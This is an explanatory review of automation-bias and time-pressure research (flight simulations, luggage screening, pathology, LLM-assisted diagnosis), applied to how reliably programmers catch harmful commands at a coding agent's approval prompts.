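Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students completed eight trials of a simplified flight simulation, each just over eight minutes long. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed marked points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

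The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six others and gave a wrong instruction on the remaining six. The table shows how many events of each kind the average student handled correctly.

| Type of event | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

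Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none. The students without an aid received no wrong instructions, so they scored 6.0 in that row only because nothing misled them.

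Even so, the aid improved performance overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events that it got wrong. But this comparison counts every event equally, and if each of those 12 had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. At an approval prompt, the difference in importance is often far greater.

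The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds. People's stated estimates of a system's reliability are therefore a poor guide to how closely they check it.

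Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Some were told that they must verify all of the aid's output, and half saw the word "Verify" beside each of its instructions. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Adding a second crew member didn't either, although that person also had multiplication problems to work through. Students who were taught about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, made an average of 2.59 errors of commission out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after the standard training. This teaching did not reduce errors of omission.

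These results suggest that adding a reminder to the prompt may not improve approvals. The students who saw "Verify" followed about as many wrong instructions as everyone else, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

### Steady reliability and competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

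After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability, so they missed them only when other work competed for their attention.

Programmers who use coding agents are usually in the busier situation, because they do other work while the agent runs. The agent's reliability probably varies from task to task, but harmful proposals are so rare that programmers may experience that reliability as constant.

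### How attention drifts away

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on automation complacency and automation bias. They concluded that the two overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention.

When a person has several things to do at once, looking at the raw evidence, such as a gauge or the text of a command, takes attention away from the other tasks. If the system has usually been right, the person comes to expect this and looks at the evidence less often, or looks without taking it in. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person doesn't find out that they are checking too little, and the habit grows stronger. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". When the system eventually fails, the person overlooks the problem or follows the bad advice. If they find out, their trust drops, then slowly recovers.

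People who approve an AI's actions can go a long time without seeing a harmful proposal. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and a programmer answers 50 prompts a day, a harmful one will appear about once every 20 working days. The programmer will have approved hundreds of sound proposals in between, and may not notice the harmful one.

Experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule show that much of the problem comes from people not checking what the automation tells them. When something breaks, an alarm sounds and an automated aid offers a diagnosis. To verify it, the participant usually has to click on two to four readings, which each appear for ten seconds. Researchers can therefore compare the readings a person opened with the ones they needed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises two earlier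 studies of this kind, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who did so had generally not verified it properly. Among participants who had opened every reading they needed, only a minority made the error.

Manzey and colleagues distinguish people who skip some of the evidence from people who see that the evidence contradicts the automated aid but follow it anyway. They also found signs of a third pattern, "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people open the right reading but don't process what it shows. An approval system that records whether someone expanded the details of a command could detect the first pattern, but not the other two.

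Manzey and colleagues tested diagnostic aids on 56 engineering students. One aid worked much like an approval step. It proposed a diagnosis and a repair plan, then carried out the plan if the student confirmed it. The others gave only a diagnosis, or a diagnosis with a list of steps for the student to carry out. All of the aids improved performance and reduced workload, but complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did.

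In other studies, how much the aid did made a difference. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Wrong information did more damage when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the reverse in the life-support simulation: people checked diagnoses for longer when the system would act by itself unless they vetoed it. But only the veto version gave them a fixed time to decide, so the cause of the difference is unclear. An agent's proposals always recommend an action, so Sarter and Schroeder's result is the more worrying one for approval steps.

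### Experts, training and instructions

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. In one experiment they describe, pilots with about 440 hours of flying noticed more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In another, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had worked without the device.

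The pattern in medicine is similar. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, supposedly from an AI system. Accuracy fell at every level of experience, but the more experienced radiologists were less likely to follow the suggestions.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Training can still reduce the errors. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the two kinds of error cut errors of commission by about a third. In the life-support simulation, people who had seen the aid fail during practice were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure affected people more strongly than a run of good performance did. Practice with real failures therefore looks more promising than instructions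 to be careful, and it supplies the feedback that people lack in everyday use.

People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a simulator study in which every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. Yet in interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such an alert, not shut it down. This is another reason to be wary of programmers' own accounts of how carefully they read permission requests.

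### Anchoring, habituation and alarms

Automation bias resembles several other effects, and the remedies differ.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one encounters. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although they had no reason to treat the wheel's number as evidence. Anchoring can therefore occur without automation or trust in the source, and an anchored person may examine all the evidence but adjust too little. Anchoring and automation bias can combine, as when a doctor sees a program's diagnosis first and interprets every later symptom in its light.

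Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. A programmer who has seen the same prompt 500 times may press yes before reading it, even if they distrust the agent. Changing how the prompt looks may restore their attention for a while, but it would do little for a programmer who notices the prompt and skips the check because the agent is usually right.

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes two responses to alarms. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is carrying on as normal while it is silent. People soon stop complying with a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast, but they may still rely on its silence and sleep soundly. If it once fails to sound during a real fire, they will probably stop trusting its silence. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance leads to errors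 of omission.

Most of the commands that trigger an approval prompt are harmless, so a programmer who treats every prompt as a warning will experience nearly all of them as false alarms, and compliance will fall. Fewer prompts would help, but the programmer would then depend more on the software's rules to stop every dangerous command, which is reliance in Meyer's sense.

### When skipping the check makes sense

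A person who trusts a system that is nearly always right may be making good use of their time. Moray and Inagaki (2000) therefore objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". A missed failure does not prove that someone was complacent, because a person can look at only one thing at a time, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures.

Moray and Inagaki argue that researchers first have to work out the optimal amount of checking, and can call people complacent only if they check less than that. In Skitka's flight simulation, for example, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds. If the other tasks were important enough to justify only one brief glance at the gauges every 20 seconds, a student who kept perfectly to that schedule would miss half of these events without being complacent by this standard. Aerossurance's *Complacency*,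 an aviation consultancy's article about safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* follows this advice by defining an optimal checking strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, and it assigns a penalty to departures from that strategy. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. Surprisingly, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

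Skitka's results are open to both readings. Students with the aid were no better at the joystick task than students without it, and they reported putting in just as much effort. So they do not seem to have used the attention they saved for anything useful, which suggests neglect. But they were taking part for course credit, and a wrong response had almost no consequences for them.

For an approval prompt, a simple comparison of costs and benefits gives the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. A check is worth making if

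p × L × Δ > w × t

where p is the chance that the proposal is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, Δ (delta) is how much the check raises the chance of catching the harm, w is the value of the reviewer's time per second, and t is the length of the check in seconds. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average, and the right side is what the check costs.

Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and that a check takes 30 seconds, costs $0.50 of the reviewer's time, and raises the chance of catching a harmful proposal by 70 percentage points. The first row of the table combines these figures with a large loss, and the second with a small loss. Each remaining row changes one assumption from the first row.

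| Case | Average loss prevented | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful action would cost $10,000 | $7.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| A harmful action would cost $50 | $0.035 | $0.50 | No |
| The check raises the chance of a catch by only 5 points | $0.50 | $0.50 | Break-even |
| The reviewer is so rushed that 30 seconds is worth $10 | $7.00 | $10.00 | No |
| The reviewer would bear only a twentieth of the loss | $0.35 | $0.50 | Not for the reviewer |

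With these figures, a check pays for itself only if the possible loss exceeds about $714. Checking 1,000 low-stakes proposals would take more than eight hours and prevent $35 of damage on average. Someone who approves such proposals without checking them is not biased, even if one turns out to be harmful.

The third row applies to reviewers whose d′ is low. They gain little from checking even when the stakes are high. A clearer prompt or a more knowledgeable reviewer would be the better remedy, though their employer might call them complacent.

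### Why people cannot simply trust their own estimate

This defence of skipping checks assumes that reviewers know p and L, but they rarely do. Deleting a folder may do no harm if a backup exists, but it may destroy weeks of work if one does not. The chance of harm is even harder to estimate. Under the rule of three, a rough statistical guide, an event that has not happened in n independent trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/n. After 300 approvals without a problem, the rate of harmful proposals could therefore still be 1%, ten times the figure in the table.

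To justify skipping a 30-second check when $10,000 is at stake, a reviewer would need to know that fewer than about one proposal in 14,000 is harmful. By the rule of three, establishing this takes roughly 42,000 approvals without a harmful one, and those approvals count as evidence only if the reviewer would have noticed the harm. Reviewers who stop checking also stop collecting the information they could use to decide to start again.

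In May 2015, a team of railway workers near Doncaster, England, had a near miss with a train, according to Aerossurance's account of an official investigation. They had earlier walked back from their work site while trains were running, without incident. After lunch, they assumed they could do the same again without having the line blocked, though one uneventful walk was very little evidence that it was safe. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part.

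Each check also gives the reviewer evidence of how reliable the agent is, a benefit the formula leaves out. That makes early checks more valuable than later ones, and it justifies checking a few proposals at random even after a long run of good ones.

Proposals also differ in risk. A two-second glance costs about three cents at the same rate of pay, and is often enough to tell whether a command only reads files or deletes them. Suppose that one prompt in 50 puts $10,000 at risk, and that the reviewer can identify it at a glance. Fully checking only those prompts gains an average of $6.50 per check, or about 13 cents per prompt overall, which is roughly four times the cost of the glance. Skipping the full check is therefore often sensible, but approving without looking at all is much harder to justify.

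Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, proposes that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. At an approval prompt, a person who failed to see the risk has p or L wrong and needs better information. A person who accepted it may have both right but be accepting a loss that will fall on someone else.

### Making people accountable

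Accountability should therefore make people check more, since it shifts some of the loss onto the person who decides. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, again with students. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

Mosier and colleagues tried the same approach with professional pilots, but making some of them accountable for how they handled the automation had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful. The experimenter's demand may have added little because pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, whereas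 the students had nothing at stake until someone asked them to explain themselves.

Most people who approve an agent's actions probably fall somewhere between these two groups. An organisation that puts an employee's name on every approval may get more checking, provided the employee expects someone to examine the decisions. If it mainly holds the employee accountable for finishing quickly, it penalises the time spent on each check.

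### Wrong advice from language models

The older experiments used gauges and simple alarms, but more recent research suggests the problem also occurs with AI systems that write fluent explanations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes from early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias and weaken critical thinking. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling images. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, as the cost-benefit rule would predict, and when they viewed AI favourably.

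*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with diagnostic advice from the language model GPT-4o available. The advice available to half of the physicians was all sound, but the researchers had planted errors in the other half's advice on three of the six cases.

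Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the drop on those cases was about 28 points if performance on the others was unaffected.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Still, physicians with recent training in judging AI output did not reliably make up for the model's errors. They averaged 12.5 minutes per case, while a programmer rarely spends even one minute on an approval prompt.

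## What time pressure does to acceptance

Time pressure might lead people who approve an agent's actions to check less and so accept more bad proposals. But it might also make accepting the better choice, because a rushed check catches less than a careful one. We can't tell which has happened from an experiment that shows only that hurried people accept more.

### Deadlines, queues and other work

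People are under time pressure when they have, or feel they have, less time to make a decision than a proper check would take. The pressure can come from a deadline on each decision, a queue of decisions, or the wish to get on with other work.

Under a deadline, an airport screener might have five seconds for each bag. Time saved on one bag doesn't carry over to the next, so the screener can only choose the best answer based on the evidence gathered so far. The default outcome also matters, since a bag the screener hasn't judged in time may either go through or be stopped.

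When requests arrive in a queue, the time limit applies to the whole batch. An employee who must answer 60 requests in an hour has an average of one minute for each, but could spend ten seconds on most of them and ten minutes on one that looks suspicious. Each careful check leaves less time for the other requests, so the employee also has to judge which ones to check carefully.

Programmers who use coding agents often have no deadline or queue. They can take as long as they like to answer a prompt, but they hurry because they want to get on with their own work, as the interviewees of Salerno and colleagues described. Taking longer leaves them less time for whatever they would otherwise be doing.

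Most experiments impose deadlines, which are easy to control. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) instead tightened the timing towards the end of a simulated strike-planning mission and let participants decide how to divide the remaining time (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*). Participants then asked the automation for help significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. People can ask a system for help more often without accepting more of its answers, so this result alone is weak evidence about approval.

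### When a hurried person should accept more

Suppose a person and a decision aid both judge whether X-rays of luggage show a weapon. The aid is right 80% of the time, the two make their errors independently, and a missed weapon and a false alarm are equally bad. With nine seconds for each X-ray, the person is right 85% of the time. The two will disagree on about 29 of every 100 X-rays. The person is right on about 17 of these and the aid on about 12 (41%), so the person should keep their own answer.

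Now suppose the person has only 4.5 seconds and is right 70% of the time. The person and the aid will disagree about 38 X-rays, and the aid will be right about 24 of them, or 63%. The person should now accept the aid's answer when they disagree, because the person has become less accurate and the aid has not changed.

In general, if the aid is right with probability a and the person with probability h, then

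chance that the aid is right in a disagreement = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The table applies the formula to three aids.

| Accuracy of the aid | Aid right in a disagreement, person has 9 seconds (85% accurate) | Aid right in a disagreement, person has 4.5 seconds (70% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 39% |
| 80% | 41% | 63% |
| 95% | 77% | 89% |

Time pressure changes the best policy only for the 80% aid. With or without time pressure, a person should keep their own answer when using the 60% aid and accept the aid's answer when using the 95% aid. Hurried people are therefore relying on an aid sensibly if their extra acceptance depends on how good the aid is. People who accept more advice regardless of the aid's quality will do better with a good aid and worse with a poor one.

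Hurry can make it right to refuse more at an approval prompt, because missing a harmful action is much worse than refusing a safe one. Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful and that hurrying lowers a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) from 3.3 to 0.8. By the formula given earlier for the best criterion, if a missed harm is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the careful reviewer should refuse about 2% of proposals and the hurried one almost none. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad, the careful reviewer should refuse about 18% and the hurried one more than 99%. In practice, refusing more means leaving the prompt open until there is time to read it, which a programmer can do but a screener with a moving belt cannot.

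In more open-ended work, the value of relying on an AI also depends on the time available. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some of them conflicting, and asked for an essay that reached a reasoned decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. With 10 minutes, people who could use a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began by working alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they probably could not have told which way of working suited the time they had.

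### Hurrying with good and bad aids

Rice and Keller (2009) found that time pressure could improve people's use of an aid. Tunstall and Rice (2013) explain in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* that people with a highly reliable aid and plenty of time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and matched or beat the aid.

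These people were in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table. They should have been deferring to the aid all along, and time pressure left them too little time to find reasons not to.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied both the time available and the reliability of an aid for finding targets in a simulated drone task. Participants were more likely to depend on the aid when they had less time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when reliability was low. Rice and colleagues saw time pressure as a possible way to correct under-reliance on good systems.

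That would be a risky fix, because it works only if someone already knows the system is good. Some of the loss with the poor aid may have come from people searching less well when hurried, regardless of how they used the advice. Even so, the results show no sign that hurried people became choosier about which aid to follow.

In later experiments, Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, and the benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find. This makes sense because a person who can spot a target at a glance loses little accuracy by hurrying and has less reason to defer to the automation.

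*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports that students who were hurried in their first session with an aid kept complying with it in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it, and performed just as well. The 72 students each completed two sessions, either hurried or unhurried, with an aid that was 95% reliable.

That habit was worth keeping with a 95% reliable aid and equal costs, but it could be harmful when people approve an agent's actions. A programmer who starts approving commands at a glance during a busy week may keep doing so in a quiet one, or after switching the agent to a task it does less reliably.

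### Hurrying through a visual search

The drone studies suggest that hurried people rely on their aids, but results from luggage-screening experiments are less consistent. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images. Each person had a countdown of either five or ten seconds per image. For half of the images, participants first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time. The rest of the image was greyed out, and participants uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they examined.

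Accuracy fell from 90.4% with ten seconds to 83.7% with five, and sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96. Most of the loss came from missed weapons, while false alarms rose less. Hurried participants also shifted their criterion, requiring more evidence before they reported a threat. The rules may explain part of that shift, since an image that timed out counted as "no threat". An approval prompt has the opposite default, because an unanswered proposal stays blocked.

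When there was no weapon, hurried participants stopped after uncovering less of the image. Participants with the aid also stopped sooner on these images. Deciding that a bag is safe takes longer than finding a gun in it, because the screener has to search the whole bag. Similarly, a reviewer has to read all of a long command to know it is safe, and a hurried one is likely to stop before reaching the harmful part.

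Time pressure did not make participants depend more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that the pressure was much weaker than in the drone studies, the aid was only moderately reliable, and the task was fairly easy. People were more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had some reason not to defer to it. But the aid's sensitivity was 2.59, lower than the unhurried participants' but well above the hurried participants'. By the reasoning in the X-ray example, the hurried group should probably have relied on it more than they did.

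In another pair of luggage-screening experiments, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray, and the aid gave its verdict either before or after they inspected the image. When the verdict came first, hurrying reduced people's performance with or without an aid. When it came afterward, hurrying reduced performance only for people without an aid. Hurrying did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

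In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked people to find target letters in an image, in a simulated medical task. Time pressure lowered sensitivity when people worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when hurried, and also when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that they followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. However much time they had, people with the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone.

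These results suggest that accuracy can stay steady when reviewers hurry because it comes mostly from the system, and the reviewer contributes little at any speed. An employer who sees no drop in accuracy may therefore be wrong to conclude that the review works well under pressure. A reviewer who contributes little is of little use at an approval step, where the person has to notice the few cases in which the agent is wrong.

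### Advice before or after a first judgement

The order of advice matters for approval because the person always sees the agent's proposal first. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared showing people advice before and after they made an initial decision, using a game about treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, which participants used to work out the best treatment.

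An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It scored 0.70, with half marks for the less effective medicine. Some participants saw its recommendation together with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A third group got a random mix of puzzles with advice from the start, puzzles with advice after a first answer, and puzzles with no advice. A smaller group had no AI.

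Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, then turned red and kept counting, but participants didn't have to stop. The other showed how much time was left in the session, during which they had to treat as many aliens as possible. Participants who weren't under time pressure saw no timers.

Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of flawed recommendations, whether second-best or wrong, that matched the participant's answer.

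| When people saw the AI's advice | First experiment (159 people), no timers | First experiment, timers | Second experiment (316 people), no timers | Second experiment, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| Random mixture | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

For advice shown with the puzzle, the five-point rise in the first experiment could be chance (p = 0.13). The 18-point rise in the second is probably not chance (p = 0.008), but based on the standard errors, it could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 29 points.

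The experiments' designs probably explain much of the difference. In the first experiment, the same people switched between working with and without timers every five minutes. After one timed block, they kept working quickly without the timers, so the untimed blocks no longer showed how unhurried people behave. In the second experiment, each person worked either with or without timers for the full 20 minutes. The students in the retention experiment also carried a hurried habit forward, over a longer period.

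Hurried participants in the second experiment had more reason to follow the AI. Without it, people scored 0.66 when unhurried and 0.51 when hurried, while the AI scored 0.70 throughout. Those who saw its advice with the puzzle lost little accuracy under time pressure, scoring 0.77 without timers and 0.74 with them, and their average time fell from 76 seconds to 41. The advice was flawed on 40% of puzzles, so an 18-point rise in acceptance of flawed advice means about seven more flawed answers copied per 100 puzzles.

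With a queue, though, errors per hour matter as well as errors per decision. At those speeds, a person without timers completes about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes and would copy between two and three flawed recommendations. With timers, they complete about 29 and would copy about seven. The extra errors are worth making in the game because the hurried person also cures many more aliens, but they wouldn't be for someone who approves commands if one of those errors could delete a database.

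People who over-relied in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split the hurried participants in the random-mixture group by how much they over-relied. On hard puzzles, the heavier over-reliers scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after they had given a first answer. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came with the puzzle.

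When people have already given an answer, hurrying can make them follow an AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately limited the time people had to form a first answer without AI and the time they then had to weigh its suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. When people had less time to weigh the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to keep their own answer.

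Anchoring could explain most of these results. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people anchor on an AI's recommendation and, when hurried, stop adjusting away from it too soon. They cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time made predictions that were further from the AI's and closer to what they knew themselves. If people reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, that answer may be the anchor instead, and time pressure would make them more likely to keep it.

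The account does not fully fit the second alien experiment, where timers also slightly raised over-reliance among people who had answered first, from 36% to 44%, even though they had only 20 seconds to reconsider. Hurried first answers may have been worse, which gave people more reason to change them. But if the account is broadly right, it is bad news for approval prompts, because the programmer sees the agent's command before forming their own answer. Asking them to guess each command in advance would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

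In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation in a task much like the vehicle task of Gegoff and colleagues. With less time, people judged the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload, and showing them more of the system's working did not remove the effect. Lower accuracy could come from accepting more bad advice, rejecting more good advice, or both.

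### Pathologists under a countdown

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, which helps determine whether a genetic test will be reliable.

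Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI's mistakes were realistic because it was a working system. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. They counted automation bias in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, where an expert who had been correct alone gave an incorrect estimate after incorrect advice from the AI. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong estimate.

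The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right. The rate must have been higher among cases where the first judgement was correct and the AI's advice was wrong. But nobody judged the images twice without AI, and experts often disagree about tumour percentages, so some of the 38 might have changed from correct to wrong on a second look anyway.

There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without, but as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, a real increase could easily go undetected with counts this small. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Errors varied so much from case to case that, with so few cases, the 8.4-point difference is well within what chance could produce.

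The better evidence is how far experts moved towards the AI across all the images. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI's| + |final − first|)

where the three terms are the expert's estimate with AI, the expert's estimate alone and the AI's estimate. An expert who first said 30%, saw the AI's 50% and settled on 40% would score 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means no movement and a score of 1 means complete agreement with the AI. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). An earlier preprint on confirmation bias, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), gives 0.49 and 0.55, also from 560 assessments. The data are probably the same, so the preprint should not count as a second confirmation.

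This extra reliance did not clearly make the experts less accurate. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. Experts with AI and a countdown were more accurate than experts with neither, even though the AI sometimes misled them.

A pathologist can move an estimate a few points towards an AI's, so a slightly stronger tendency to follow the AI usually does slight harm. But a programmer reviewing an AI's command can only allow or refuse it. The same small increase leaves most of the programmer's decisions unchanged and turns refusal into approval in a few doubtful cases.

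Rosbach and colleagues also doubt that their countdown reproduces time pressure in a clinic, which usually comes from the number of cases. A pathologist with a long list can slow down for a difficult slide and make up the time on easy ones. This might protect the difficult cases, or the pathologist might misjudge which cases are difficult.

### Why the size of the effect varies

The most consistent finding, seen in the X-ray, medical-image, pathology and second alien experiments, is that people judge less well without help when they hurry. The first alien experiment is an exception, with nearly equal unaided scores of 0.58 and 0.59, but there the hurried habits had spread to the untimed blocks. In experiments that tracked what people looked at, hurried people also examined less of the evidence before deciding that nothing was wrong.

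Time pressure often makes people accept more advice, but this effect is less dependable. It appeared in the drone experiments, where the pressure was severe, and in the second alien experiment, where the puzzles were laborious and the advice came first. It did not appear in the 2021 luggage experiment, which had milder pressure, an easier task and a mediocre aid. Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI less when they had little time to reconsider an answer of their own. Research on anchoring outside AI is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of consumer price judgements in which time pressure had no significant effect.

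These results also can't be averaged into one number, because they measure different things. The 18-point rise in the alien game is in the share of flawed recommendations that people copied, while the pathologists' 0.06 is a change in how far they moved towards an estimate that was often right. Even on a common scale, the effect would depend on how much accuracy a person loses by hurrying and how often they already follow the system. For example, someone who accepts 95% of proposals when unhurried can accept at most 5 percentage points more when rushed.

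For approval prompts, the direction of time pressure's effect is easier to predict than its size. The proposal comes first, the reviewer seldom has an answer ready, and reading a command properly can be laborious. In the experiments, these conditions favoured more acceptance under pressure. But 40% of the recommendations in the alien game were flawed and 15% of the luggage aid's verdicts were wrong, so participants had regular reminders to be careful. Where only one proposal in a hundred or a thousand is harmful, reviewers may accept nearly everything even without time pressure.

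None of these experiments tested the hurry of programmers who decide for themselves how long to look. In everyday use, it is therefore hard to tell whether hurrying causes over-reliance or results from it. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-relied more also answered faster, with or without timers. If a company finds that its fastest approvers miss the most harmful commands, they may be missing them because they hurry, or hurrying because they already trust the agent. Giving them more time would help only if hurrying is the cause.

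## How often people catch an agent's harmful actions

The advice from most of the aids described so far varied from case to case, but an agent's request for approval always amounts to advice to allow the action.

### Advice that never changes

Advice is evidence only if it is more likely in one kind of case than in the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, expresses this in odds:

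odds of harm after the advice = odds of harm before × (chance of this advice if harmful ÷ chance of this advice if harmless)

Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful, and a separate warning tool flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

| What the reviewer sees | Ratio in brackets | Chance that the proposal is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The warning tool flags the proposal | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 | 8.3% |
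| The warning tool does not flag it | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 | 0.1% |
| The agent proposes the action | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1% |

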